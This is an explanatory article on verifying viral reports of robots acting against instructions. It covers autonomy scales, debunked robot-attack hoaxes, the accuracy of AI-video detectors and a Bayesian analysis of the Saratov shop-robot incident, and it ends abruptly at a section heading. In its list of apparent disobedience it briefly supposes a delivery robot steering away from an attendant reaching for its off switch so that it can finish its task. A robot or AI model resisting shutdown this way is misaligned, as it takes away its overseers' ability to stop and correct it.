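# Verifying reports of autonomous robots acting against human instructions

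## What must a report of a disobedient robot prove?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, processes the readings with software and moves in response. Short videos and news stories regularly claim that a robot attacked, resisted or escaped the people in charge of it. Some of these stories are based on real injuries, and others on a performance or a person off camera with a remote control. To verify such a story, an investigator must find out what happened, what made the robot move, and whether the movement went against an instruction the robot had received. Reporters tend to reduce these questions to one word, "autonomous" or "rogue", which is of little use until the reader knows what causes a robot's movements.

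### Five sources of movement

Nearly everything a robot does comes from one of five sources, or from several of them at once.

The simplest alternative explanation for a robot's apparent disobedience is a live operator. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance with a joystick, a headset or a motion-capture suit. This control can be very fine. *OpenHLM* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that walk and handle objects, describes one method in which the operator's body sets targets for 29 joints and for the tilt and turning speed of the robot's trunk, so the operator controls even the lifting of a foot.

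Scripted motion is movement recorded or programmed in advance and played back on a trigger, such as a dance or a kick. *10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research*, a review of experiments with the small humanoid NAO, describes a scripted robot as one that runs through its pattern "despite the external factors". A scripted kick therefore continues even if somebody has walked into its path.

Underneath there is usually a controller, the software that turns a desired posture or speed into motor forces many times a second. A common textbook form compares the angle a joint should have with the angle it does have:

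torque = k₁ × (desired angle − measured angle) − k₂ × joint speed

Here k₁ sets the stiffness of the joint and k₂ damps its motion. If someone holds the arm back, the gap between the two angles remains and the motor keeps pushing. That person may well say that the robot fought back, but the formula has no term for a person or an order.

A learned policy is a controller that engineers train, by trial and error or from examples, to map sensor readings to movements. Trial-and-error training (reinforcement learning) has become a dominant method for legged walking, according to *ExtremControl* (2026); engineers train the policy in simulation and then transfer it to a real robot. Nobody programs each movement, so the robot can surprise its engineers by, for example, flinging out an arm.

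The last of the five is the language-model planner, which takes in instructions and camera images and chooses the robot's next action, such as "go to the table", while a policy or controller moves the legs. It is the most likely of the five to receive an order in words. A policy trained only to walk takes in things like joint angles, body tilt and a commanded speed, so it doesn't receive a shouted "stop".

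Real machines combine these kinds of control. Engineers often train a humanoid's policy to follow motion-capture or animation data, so the dance comes from a script even though the robot learned to balance through training. In shared control, a person decides some things, such as direction, and software decides others, such as balance. *Stiffness Copilot* (2026) describes human commands and an assistive policy "blended in real time". In another version, a person in virtual reality drives the upper body while a learned policy handles balance and walking. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (Kosanovic, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) describes this version as popular among manufacturers of full-sized humanoids and applies it to a miniature robot, which walked at up to 0.45 metres per second independently of what its arms were doing.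 If that robot knocked something over, a bystander would need to know whether the person or the policy was responsible.

The person and the robot can also take turns. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) gives the example of a person who carries a robot vacuum from room to room and leaves it to clean each room alone.

A robot can be autonomous in some functions and not in others, so a report has to establish what controlled each function at the moment of the event, including what set the walking direction, what moved the arm and what kept the machine upright. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of medical robotics, similarly recommends that reports in hospitals state separately what the robot can sense, plan or execute, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without continuous input, and who sets goals and can override the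 system.

Watching a robot will often not show whether it is acting autonomously or a person is operating it. *Teleopit* (2026) recorded people operating a humanoid, trained policies on the recordings, and then put a policy in the operator's place while leaving the motion tracker and the rest of the control software unchanged. With such a setup, a film could show much the same movements whether a person or a policy was in control. Eyewitnesses are not much better placed to tell. Kim and colleagues cite a six-week field study in which people's judgements of whether a robot was autonomous or teleoperated depended on their understanding of what autonomous robots can do.

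### What the autonomy scales measure

Engineers have tried to replace the single word "autonomous" with scales, so people who read stories about robots will eventually see a sentence such as "the vehicle was operating at Level 4".

That number comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It has six levels: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5). The levels differ in who performs the moment-to-moment driving and who takes over when the system cannot continue. Each level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car, so one car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. SAE International treats "autonomous" as a deprecated term, and one of its speakers,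 quoted in SAE Update (2022), said it had done so "right from day one". It also discourages "control", because saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that no human has any authority left.

A car's J3016 level of driving automation cannot show whether the car disobeyed. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intends the feature to do, and SAE International says that no complete set of tests could verify it. A Level 5 feature that cannot handle a particular road remains Level 5, and a user who should be ready to take over from a Level 3 feature keeps that role even when asleep. By the same logic, a car that did not follow its passenger's instructions would keep its level. The scale also leaves out decisions about whether, when and where to go, which are most of what a passenger would give orders about.

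*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates autonomy on three axes: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment, and independence from people. It doesn't use independence alone because machines like the washing machine can run a cycle without help, yet nobody would call them highly autonomous. The score on each axis is a weighted average of finer measures, such as the percentage of a mission that the onboard processors plan and execute. But the framework defines autonomy as a system's ability "to achieve its goals as assigned", so a robot that dropped its assignment for another project would presumably score lower or get no score.

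*Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) presents a scale from teleoperation to full autonomy. Kim and colleagues quote Beer and colleagues' definition of an autonomous robot as one that senses, plans and acts toward a task-specific goal without external control, where the goal may be "either given to or created by the robot". Whether the robot was given its goal or created it is crucial to a charge of disobedience, but a robot can meet this definition either way.

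All three scales describe how much a machine does without a person. Disobedience means that a particular act went against a particular instruction, and a robot can rate at the top of any scale for years without disobeying anyone. Some definitions are closer to what headline writers mean. *Human–Robot Interface for Embedding Sliding Adjustable Autonomy Methods* calls an agent autonomous when it can choose to act against the choices of other agents, and *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* separates self-sufficiency (doing a task without help) from self-directedness (choosing one's own goals). But researchers seldom use "autonomy" to mean defiance. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 papers on human-robot interaction and found 238 that used "autonomy" or related words only as a label. Of the 235 that defined the word or implied a definition, 178 meant the absence of a human operator.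 Only one paper made use of an ability to disregard human commands.

### The five links

Since no scale will do the work, it has to be done claim by claim. "The robot acted against instructions" contains five claims, and the whole fails if any one of them does:

1. The event occurred as shown.
2. No person directed the movement.
3. Nobody arranged the scene or scripted the movement beforehand.
4. An instruction covering the case reached the robot.
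5. The robot's own decision process, and not a fault, selected the contrary act.

An autonomy claim (a statement that a robot chose or carried out an action without a person directing it) covers only part of this list. A robot that nobody is steering has not necessarily chosen what it does. Kim and colleagues distinguish what people do while a robot runs from what they specified before it started. A robot with the program "forward one metre, turn left" needs no operator, but it still goes exactly where a person sent it. A staged demonstration, a scene arranged in advance and shown as if it were spontaneous, complicates this further because the robot may really be running on its own software while the people around it are acting.

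A robot can disobey only an order it received, so the report must show that the order reached the component that chooses the robot's actions, in a form that component could use. It isn't enough that the sound of a spoken order reached the robot's casing. The order must also cover the situation the robot was in. "Clean the hall", for example, doesn't specify what to do about a man standing in the hall.

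Software counts as a decision process if it had at least two actions available and the human's order was one of its inputs.

### What only looks like disobedience

Several quite different things can make a robot appear to defy someone:

- Malfunction: a joint sensor slips, the controller works from the wrong angle, and the arm swings into a worker.
- Misread instruction: a guest says "don't come in", and the speech software passes on "come in".
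- Obedience to a bad instruction: a manager orders a warehouse robot to clear the aisle, and it pushes away a trolley on which somebody is leaning.
- Refusal by design: a driver asks for the wheel in the middle of a tight curve, and the automated system hands it over only gradually.
- Resistance in pursuit of a goal: a robot with orders to finish a delivery steers away from an attendant who is reaching for its off switch, because being off would end the delivery.

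SAE International, which gives the example of the car in the curve, allows a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle to delay handing control to the user if the delay prevents a hazard or smooths the handover. Such a vehicle may also keep driving in a fast convoy with small gaps until it has left the convoy. But a Level 3 feature should give up control when the user asks, so the same two-second delay can be a defect in a Level 3 car.

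A robot that refuses an instruction by design can satisfy all five links: the event is real, nobody is steering the robot, nobody staged the moment, the request arrived, and working software declined it. The links establish that a robot's software overrode an instruction, but showing that it did so for a goal of its own requires evidence that the robot was aiming at something. Kim and colleagues count a robot's involvement as goal-oriented only if it has an internal representation that keeps it on target; a robot that wanders at random has no operator, but it has no goal either. A rough test is to block the robot's first route. A faulty arm will usually repeat its motion, whereas a system pursuing a goal should look for another way to the same end.

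### An invented case

Suppose a 20-second clip from a trade fair shows an attendant saying "stop" to a humanoid robot. The robot keeps walking, raises an arm and knocks him down. The caption reads "AI robot ignores order, attacks staff".

A visitor's phone video confirms the fall. It also includes four seconds missing from the clip, in which the attendant steps backwards into the robot's path. The event happened, but not quite as the clip shows. The robot's event log is a time-stamped record of its sensor readings, the commands it received and its actions. It contains forward commands from a handset up to the moment of contact, because a colleague outside the frame was steering the robot. The colleague had also pressed a button for a friendly wave, which raised the robot's arm. When the robot bumped into the attendant, its learned balance policy threw the same arm outwards.

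The last part of the claim to check is the order to stop. The robot had a microphone for its greeting routine, but the microphone wasn't connected to the walking software. Only a button on the handset could have stopped the legs, and nobody pressed it. Because no component that moved the robot received the word "stop", no part of the robot chose whether to obey. The caption is right only that the robot fell.

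The caption could hold up better if the log contained no handset commands or playback, the speech software had correctly transcribed "stop" and passed it to a language-model planner, the sensors and motors were working, and the planner's recorded output was "continue forward". The robot would then have acted against an instruction, though the word "attacks" would need further evidence. The planner might have treated the order as meant for someone else, applied a manufacturer's rule about strangers' commands, or continued because stopping would have prevented it from reaching a goal. An investigator could hardly tell which without running the situation repeatedly with the details changed.

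### How the doubts combine

Suppose now that an investigator thinks each of the five links 90% likely. If they are independent of one another, the chance that all five hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. Every part of the story looks solid, and the story as a whole is not far above a coin toss.

Usually, however, the links are not independent. The evidence that the event occurred, that nobody was steering and that nobody scripted it may all come from whoever posted the clip. If all three claims are true if that person is honest and false if not, they count as a single link at 90%, and the probability that every link holds rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Ruling out one doubt can also make another more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an operator moved the arm, a 10% chance that a script did and an 80% chance that the robot's own software did. If a log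 then rules out the operator, the chance of a script rises to about 11%, because the probabilities of the two remaining explanations must add up to 100%. Five links at 90% each can have a joint probability anywhere from 50%, if no two of them ever fail together, to 90%, if they only ever fail together.

It is safer to estimate the probability of each link assuming the earlier ones hold, then multiply those estimates. The origin of each piece of evidence also matters. Ten articles that embed the same clip provide almost no more evidence than one, while independent evidence, such as a second camera's footage or an event log, can change several of the estimates at once.

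## Did the event happen at all?

Some stories about robots that kill or escape describe events that never happened. In those cases the first of the five links fails, and nobody needs to work out who controlled the robot. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything the British fact-checking charity examines. But people were inventing robot attacks before AI could generate convincing video, and one of the most persistent stories began without any pictures of robots.

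### Twenty-nine deaths in Japan

On 10 February 2018 the American UFO writer Linda Moulton Howe gave a talk in Los Angeles about whether AI threatens human civilisation, according to Know Your Meme's *Linda Moulton Howe's Robot Uprising Conspiracy Theory*. She said that four robots under development for military use had shot 29 people dead "this week" in the laboratory of a top Japanese robotics company. According to her, workers deactivated two robots and took a third apart, but the fourth began to repair itself and connected to a satellite to learn how to rebuild itself stronger.

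The fact-checking site Snopes transcribed the story. Howe was reading from notes of a phone call on 26 August 2017, so "this week" referred to a time more than five months before she read it out. She said the caller was a former Marine who did contract work for US intelligence agencies. She did not name him, the company or any of the dead. In another telling, she said he had not seen the killings himself and was passing on something he had come across at work.

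A story with no names and no address is hard to refute directly, but investigators can look for the traces the event would have left. Twenty-nine deaths at one employer would leave bereaved families, vacant jobs and police files. Snopes pointed out that the death or disappearance of dozens of scientists should have reached the news even if a government had hidden the robots' role, and it found no such reports. Missing evidence is a stronger reason to doubt a report when the event would have left many traces, as this one would.

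Truth or Fiction, another fact-checking site, traced the spread of the story to an April 2018 post and video on a conspiracy channel. In December 2018, screenshots of what looked like a news article circulated, but no such article existed. The satire site Huzlers then published a version in which the head of the laboratory, Dexter, hides it from everyone in his family except Dee-Dee, as in the children's cartoon Dexter's Laboratory. Katzowitz reported in the Daily Dot that Howe's clip had more than 5.6 million views on Twitter.

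The words "this week" let people reuse the clip at any time. Malashenko (2022), in *Fact Check*, examined an Instagram post that presented the deaths as news from August 2022; other versions gave the date as January 2021 or moved the laboratory to South Korea. By then somebody had added pictures of Fedor, a Russian robot that can fire guns, and Atlas, a humanoid from the US company Boston Dynamics that does gymnastics. Both robots are real, but neither is Japanese, and CNN had broadcast the Fedor shots in April 2017, four months before the supposed deaths.

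A version posted on Facebook in March 2023 had more violent footage, of robots shooting at people. In *Video of robot attacking people is computer-generated parody*, Czopek (2023) identified it as the work of Corridor Digital, a Los Angeles production company that used motion capture and computer graphics to parody Boston Dynamics and published a disclaimer with each film. The source list in that PolitiFact article dates the parodies to June and October 2019, so the footage was made almost two years after the deaths it was supposed to show.

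Dunya News' *No evidence that four AI robots killed 29 scientists* (2023) reports that Reuters also looked into the claim and found no evidence for it in either country. An official at Japan's economy ministry told Reuters the ministry knew of no basis for it. Five years of retelling had added new dates, a second country and several sets of pictures, but no source besides Howe, so the case against the story hardly depends on the ministry's denial, which a reader who suspects a cover-up will give little weight.

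### The "angry" warehouse robot

In May 2023, an Instagram account posted what looked like security-camera footage from a warehouse. In the video, a robot lets a box fall from a conveyor belt. A second robot smashes the belt and throws a box at a worker when he raises his hands. Text over the video described the robot as "angry".

O'Rourke (2023), in *Are we seeing a machine uprising?*, found a TikTok handle in the picture and followed it to the original, which Luke Pilgrim had posted on 31 January 2022. Pilgrim co-owns Sozo Bear Films, a company in the US state of Georgia that makes short science-fiction and horror films. Under the original post, the account had told a viewer that the company made the film in Blender, a 3D animation program. *Fact Check* (2023), by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, reports that the company then confirmed to the site by email that it had used visual effects,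 and sent a link to its own video on how it made the scene.

Sozo Bear Films remarked that many people see the film but never the explanation. Many viewers also missed Corridor Digital's disclaimers. Both film-makers had been open about their work, and the hoaxes began when other people copied the images without the explanation.

### AI-generated robots in 2026

Sozo Bear Films needed animation skills to create its robot, but someone using a video generator needs only a written prompt or a starting picture. In September 2026, an AI-generated video of a robot fleeing a hospital appeared on social media.

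The Indian news channel Aaj Tak checked one such clip, which shows a humanoid robot running through traffic. People who shared it claimed that the robot had decided on its own to flee a hospital, or that it had left an American laboratory without any command. Aaj Tak's fact-checkers noticed the word "Runlance" on an ambulance. Video generators often produce lettering that looks right from a distance but doesn't spell real words. The fact-checkers then ran a reverse image search on still frames from the clip, which led them to a TikTok account called "mAIson | AI Film Studio" that often posts videos of humanoid robots. The account had posted the same clip on 11 September, clearly labelled as AI.

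The misspelling of "ambulance" was only weak evidence that the clip was AI-generated, because heavy compression can also garble small letters and a better generator might have spelt the word correctly. The account that posted the clip was much stronger evidence, because it belonged to a self-described AI studio and its page showed other clips of the same kind. An uploader could put an AI label on somebody else's real film, but that is an unlikely explanation here.

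Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), published on 22 September, describes many of these videos. A white humanoid in a blue hospital gown leaps over café tables and traffic cones with police behind it, often under captions styled like live news. One X account wrote on 13 September that the robot "turned and ran on its own" and added, "This isn't staged. This isn't a demo." In other clips, the word "ARECN" is painted on a road, with its R upside down, and a corner shop is called "Policeice". Lead Stories suggests that the makers may have used footage of a human parkour athlete to guide the robot's movements. If so, natural-looking motion is not evidence that a clip is real. Two months later, another *Prebunk* from Lead Stories (2026) covered videos in the same trend that showed robots fighting in arenas.

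Detection software had more trouble with a video that supposedly showed a race at the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026. Anika K (2026), in *AI-Generated Video Shared To Show a Race*, reports that the video detectors failed on it, probably because it showed no human faces, but a tool for still images rated screenshots from it as very likely AI-generated. The uploader settled the matter by confirming to the Indian news site The Quint that the video was AI-made, as they had already written in the comments.

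Detection tools have also done better than this with robots. *AI Video Shared As Chinese Robots Being Trained For War* (Das, 2026) reports that several tools flagged a 49-second film of armed robots at target practice, which had circulated as a test by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree.

### The order of checks

The easiest check, and the one that most often ends the inquiry, is to find the earliest upload. An investigator can run a reverse search on several frames, read any handle or logo in the picture, and search for phrases from the caption. If a copy is older than the supposed event, the clip can't show that event. Finding no older copy doesn't confirm the claim, because the search may have missed one. Careful searchers can also disagree slightly about the date. In 2023 a clip of a robot throwing punches circulated as the work of Boston Dynamics; Snopes dates its first appearance on TikTok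 to 29 April and Full Fact to 30 April.

The next step is to check the uploader. The boxing clip had a watermark reading "@boston_dynamic", but the account behind it was called "Botsom_Dynamics", and the real Boston Dynamics had no TikTok page. It is worth spending ten minutes on an account's other posts, its description of itself and its replies to comments, since they contained the answer in the warehouse and Beijing cases.

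The investigator should then check whether the shop signs, road markings and buildings fit the named city, and whether the robot matches the model it is said to be. Robots are easier to identify than people because manufacturers publish so much film of them. Full Fact noticed that the boxing robot was plain white, whereas Boston Dynamics put a blue logo on the front of its machines, and Snopes found the body simpler than that of the real Atlas. The backflip in the clip didn't help identify the robot, because the real Atlas can do one too.

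Footage from a second person's camera is the best evidence that an event took place. A robot running through a crowded city centre would pass dozens of phones, dashboard cameras and shop cameras, so a chase filmed from only one angle is suspect. The second video must show the same moment from another position, with the same passers-by in the same places. A cropped or mirrored copy of the first video can look like a second angle until someone compares the two frame by frame.

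Last, the investigator should ask the firm that made or owned the robot, the police and the hospital, since they would have to know about the event. This step comes last because the investigator can then ask a precise question, such as "Did an ambulance attend this address on this date?", which gets a better answer than a link to a video. A failure to reply, such as Boston Dynamics' failure to reply to Snopes, proves nothing. A denial from the manufacturer is weaker than one from a hospital, because the manufacturer has a reason to play down a real accident.

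A clip that passes all these checks probably shows something that happened in front of a camera, though someone may have staged it.

### Content credentials and watermarks

A content credential, a signed record of origin attached to a file, can shorten the search. Under the main industry standard, C2PA, the camera or program that makes a video records what it did, adds a digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Anyone can check the file with a free tool, and the fingerprint won't match if the content has changed since it was signed.

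A watermark is part of the picture itself. It may be a visible logo or a faint pattern in the pixels that only software can read. Unlike a note attached to the file, it stays in the copy when somebody films the screen or copies the frames, though people can remove it.

OpenAI's video generator, Sora, put a moving logo on its videos and attached C2PA credentials, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* shows that both are easily lost. Within weeks of Sora's launch, several free websites offered to remove the logo. The credentials stayed in the file if the user pressed the download button, but not if they right-clicked and chose "Save as".

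The media-analysis company NewsGuard tested how that loss affects the answers viewers get when they ask a chatbot for help. Its analysts made 20 Sora videos of false claims and asked three chatbots whether they were real or AI-generated. Without the logo, Grok failed to recognise them as AI-generated in 95% of cases, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. With the logo, the failure rates fell to 30%, 7.5% and 0%. Newer chatbots may do better, but those in this test evidently succeeded mostly by reading the logo.

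A valid credential from an AI tool is strong evidence that software made or altered the video. A missing credential is much less informative. The video may have come from an ordinary phone or an AI generator that doesn't attach credentials, a website may have dropped the credential when it compressed the file, or someone may have removed it on purpose. A credential from a camera shows that a device recorded the scene, but the people in it could still have been acting.

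### How accurate are the detectors?

Nobody knows the true origin of every clip on TikTok, so researchers testing detectors in realistic conditions have to collect known fakes and put them through roughly the processing that online clips undergo. For *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), Liu, Luan and colleagues assembled 10,000 clips, about 70% of them AI-made or AI-edited and the rest real. Over half of the source footage came from YouTube videos of crime, disasters, surveillance and war. The researchers used generators to continue real clips from their first frame, and other tools to replace a person, change the lighting or extend the scene. They then put every clip through one to 20 rounds of simulated reposting, using compression settings they had measured on real uploads to six platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and WhatsApp.

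They ran 18 detectors on the result. The table shows results for four of them and for human volunteers. The last column shows how many fakes a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag only one real clip in 100.

| Detector | Fakes caught at default setting | Real clips wrongly flagged at default setting | Fakes caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 73.9% | 43.9% | 1.3% |
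| WaveRep | 11.9% | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Skyra-RL | 27.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| FIRE | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |
| People (22 clips only) | 44.5% | 33.1% | not measured |

FIRE detects every fake because it labels everything as fake. WaveRep's 14.1% is the best of the 18 results in the last column. The human figures come from 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists, and the specialists did no better than the students.

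These numbers determine how far a verdict should move an investigator. Suppose that a clip seems as likely to be fake as real, and that WaveRep, at 1% false alarms, flags it. The chance that it is fake becomes

0.141 ÷ (0.141 + 0.01) ≈ 0.93

If WaveRep doesn't flag it, the chance is

0.859 ÷ (0.859 + 0.99) ≈ 0.46

A flag from a strict detector is therefore useful, but a clean result barely changes the investigator's initial 50% estimate. A flag from D3 at its default setting raises that estimate only to about 63%.

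Reposting accounts for much of the failure. Liu and colleagues measured its effect using the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real clip (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). WaveRep scored 0.93 on their clips before any reposting and close to 0.5 after five rounds, because compression removes the fine traces it relies on. D3 held steady through the reposting but never performed well, with a score near 0.69 throughout.

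Ordinary camera faults, such as repeated refocusing or grain in poor light, raised D3's false-alarm rate on real clips by 39 percentage points. Detectors built on vision-language models missed far more fakes when the scene looked like CCTV, war, crime or an accident. One of them, Ivy-xDetector, caught these fakes at about a third of the rate it caught others. Footage of a robot attacking someone in a warehouse would belong to this group.

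A second study had a similar result. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, took 1,830 real clips of crises and other public events and used nine generators to make 16,056 fakes from their opening frames. Seven conventional detectors that had scored AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on earlier public tests averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 on these fakes, depending on the generator. Five set-ups of detectors based on language models caught 46% of the fakes before a simulation of social sharing and 1.4% after it. Human reviewers recognised as fake 68.6% of the videos from open-source generators but 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, a commercial generator. Lead Stories mentions Seedance 2.0 as an example of the tools available to makers of runaway-robot clips.

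Developers of new detectors report much better figures. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) gives an average AUC above 0.92 even under strong compression, but its test re-encodes each video only once instead of sending it through several platforms. Accuracy also depends heavily on the generator's age. The detector in *SphereVideo* (2026) correctly classified 54.75% of 400 polished clips from Seedance 2.0 and another recent generator, and 93.75% after further training. Detectors can evidently catch up with a generator once they have examples of its output, but a hoaxer can use a newer one.

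Journalists who have tried the commercial tools are similarly cautious. The New York Times ran more than 1,000 analyses on over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Rzeczpospolita's *AI zalewa sieć coraz lepszymi fałszywkami. Detektory nie nadążają* reports that few could handle video, those that could gave mixed results, and the reporters advised confirming any verdict from other sources. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP also confirm results this way, according to Dawn's *Dubious AI detectors drive ‘pay-to-humanise’ scam*, which describes how Hungarian influencers used screenshots from a sham text detector to dismiss an opposition party's campaign document as AI-made. Someone hurt by a robot could have real evidence dismissed in the same way, because shaky phone footage shot in bad light while the camera struggles to focus is the kind of genuine video that D3 often classifies as fake.

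## Was the scene staged or the robot operated by a person?

A clip can pass every check on its origin and still mislead, because real robots appear in advertisements, comedy sketches and remote-controlled demonstrations. In such cases the event happened as shown, but the second and third links are still in doubt: whether a person directed the movement, and whether somebody arranged the scene or scripted the movement beforehand. One can happen without the other, as when a hidden operator makes a robot kick a customer who knows nothing about it.

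### The shop robot in Saratov

In early September 2026, security-camera footage from Volga Store, an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, spread worldwide. In it, a customer offers his hand to a humanoid robot that the shop calls Syoma. When the robot doesn't respond, he pushes it, and it kicks at him until staff get it under control. The footage had more than nine million views on Instagram by 2 September, according to *Robot in Russian Store Kicks Back After Being Pushed* (Guevara, 2026).

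Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* gives the fullest description of the opening. An employee in a black shirt seems to introduce the customer to the robot. After the failed handshake and the push, the robot takes up a fighting stance and starts kicking only after this employee appears to touch its back. Tom's Guide notes that he may have pressed a button. Nova's *Хуманоиден робот нападна клиент на магазин, след като го бутна* (2026), a Bulgarian report, adds that the robot first took a small step back and then played music like a fight scene's soundtrack. One of its high kicks seems to have hit an employee in the groin. After about 20 seconds, the robot stopped abruptly and raised its arms into a T shape.

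Nova thought the robot looked like a G1, a humanoid made by Unitree, and Webtekno's *Rusya'da Bir İnsansı Robot, Kendisini İten Müşteriye Saldırdı!* identifies it as one. The model matters because fighting is one of the G1's usual attractions. heise online's *Everybody was Kung Fu Fighting* describes how Unitree added punches, kicks, spins and backflips to the G1's repertoire. When Unitree opened its first shop, Beijing Municipal Government's *Here Comes World's First Unitree Store* (2026) invited the public to watch the humanoids box. Kicking is therefore one of the things people buy a G1 to do, although kicking a customer is unusual.

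Volga Store published the footage itself. O São Gonçalo's *Robô entra em ‘modo combate’ e ataca cliente em loja na Rússia* reports that the shop had introduced and named the robot on social media in the days before. The Czech news site Aktuálně.cz mentions a series of comic videos called "Syoma goes on a date". It also translates the shop's caption, which said that the cause was a mystery, that Syoma was undergoing a "restart of emotions", and that the customer had got away with a fright and perhaps a new iPhone. The shop would probably have written a different caption if it had feared a lawsuit.

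Many viewers accused the people who reposted the clip of spreading AI-generated video. Tom's Guide traced it to what seems to be the shop's own Instagram account and concluded that it was "likely faked", meaning acted, rather than AI-generated. The reporter says his only real evidence is that a woman behind the desk hardly reacts. Jin (2026), in *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине*, also reports that her calm made viewers suspicious. That article includes an illustration generated with the chatbot Grok, so anyone who reverse-searches it could wrongly conclude that the whole event was AI-made.

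The reports disagree on several details. Mint's *Russian store robot video viral* says the shop posted the footage on 31 August, whereas the Beijing News (新京报) report *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍* (2026) says it surfaced on 1 September. The caption that Aktuálně.cz translates was posted on Wednesday 2 September and says the incident happened "yesterday". If Mint has the date right, the shop posted more than once and the caption's "yesterday" was wrong. Most reports call the robot Syoma and others call it Semyon, the long form of the same Russian name, but Charter 97's *В России робот вступил в драку с покупателем магазина* (2026) describes it as a saleswoman called Siona.

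The reports also differ on how the fight ended. Charter 97 says an employee went behind the robot and pressed the power button on its back. Nova says the robot stopped suddenly and lifted its arms. A robot needs power in its motors to hold its arms out sideways, so it was still switched on at that moment, and any press of the power button must have come later. The robot held a fixed pose after 20 seconds of kicking, as one would expect at the end of a stored routine, but an operator could also have caused this by switching it to another mode.

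None of these reports includes a control log or a statement from Unitree. Webtekno points out that nobody has confirmed which software mode the robot was in, and 新京报 says the shop had not responded to the suspicion of staging. The OECD's incident monitor nevertheless classed the event as an AI incident in an AI-generated entry, *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026).

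### Weighing the clues with Bayes' rule

The joking caption and the calm woman are both suggestive, and neither proves anything. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much such clues should count. In its odds form it compares two explanations:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if staged ÷ chance of the evidence if not staged)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A clue that is equally likely under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however striking it looks. The earlier estimate for the video detector WaveRep used the same rule, with a likelihood ratio of 14.1.

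In the Saratov case, "staged" means that the shop planned the scene and the customer was in on it. The numbers below are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured how often shops stage fights with robots. Suppose an investigator knows about the comic videos and so starts at even odds that the scene was staged.

| Clue | Chance if staged | Chance if not staged | Likelihood ratio | Odds of staging so far | Probability |
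|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop posts the clip with a joke | 90% | 45% | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The woman at the desk stays calm | 60% | 30% | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| An employee touches the robot's back before the kicks | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 5 to 1 | 83% |

The second column of percentages takes some imagination to fill in, and people tend to skip it. A shop that staged the fight would publish it as a joke, but a shop with a comic Instagram account might also joke about a real mishap in which nobody was hurt, so the ratio is only 2. The touch on the back is even weaker evidence, because an employee might well put out a hand to steady an expensive machine that a customer has just pushed.

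The result depends on the starting odds. An investigator who began with odds of 1 to 4 that the scene was staged, or 20%, would end at 5 to 4, or about 56%. The starting odds here already include the comic videos, so counting them again as a fourth clue would exaggerate the case for staging.

The clues may also overlap. If the staff film sketches with the robot every week, the woman may be used to seeing it kick, and she would stay calm whether or not this scene was a sketch. The ratio for her calmness might then be 1.2 instead of 2, and the final odds would fall to 2 × 1.2 × 1.25, which is 3 to 1, or 75%. As with the five links, each number has to be estimated given the earlier evidence.

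The music bears on a different question, whether the robot was playing back a routine or its balance software was just reacting to the push (Mint lists a balancing response among the possible explanations). If a fighting routine comes with music 80% of the time and a robot recovering its balance plays fight music 1% of the time, the music is 80 times as likely with a routine. That would raise the probability of a routine from 50% to about 99%.

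However, someone could have added the soundtrack while editing the clip. If the chance of that is one in four under either explanation, the chance of hearing music becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85 for a routine and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.01 ≈ 0.26 for a balance reaction. The ratio drops from 80 to about 3.3, and the probability of a routine drops from 99% to 77%. A modest doubt about the recording can thus greatly weaken a very strong clue, although a witness who heard the music in the shop would restore its strength.

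A push followed by a kick persuades most viewers that the robot was defending itself, but it is weak evidence in a viral clip. People share clips because they look like retaliation, so many famous clips will show a robot kicking after a push, whatever caused the kick. Suppose the odds that a shop robot's software would choose to retaliate start at 1 to 50, and that this sequence is 1.5 times as likely in a viral clip if it did. The odds become 1.5 to 50, a probability of about 3%.

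The footage and its source suggest that a real robot kicked at people in a real shop. The music, the practised kicks and the final pose make a stored routine the likeliest cause of the movements. The clues also favour a promotional sketch, but not strongly enough to state as fact that the shop staged one. An employee could instead have started the routine as a prank on a real customer, or pressed the wrong button while trying to steady the robot. As Ameesha S (2026) writes in *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store*, the video alone does not establish that the robot independently decided to retaliate. The reports also don't mention any instruction that the robot ignored, since neither the push nor the employee's arm around its waist was an order.

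### Escapes, a death and a walkout

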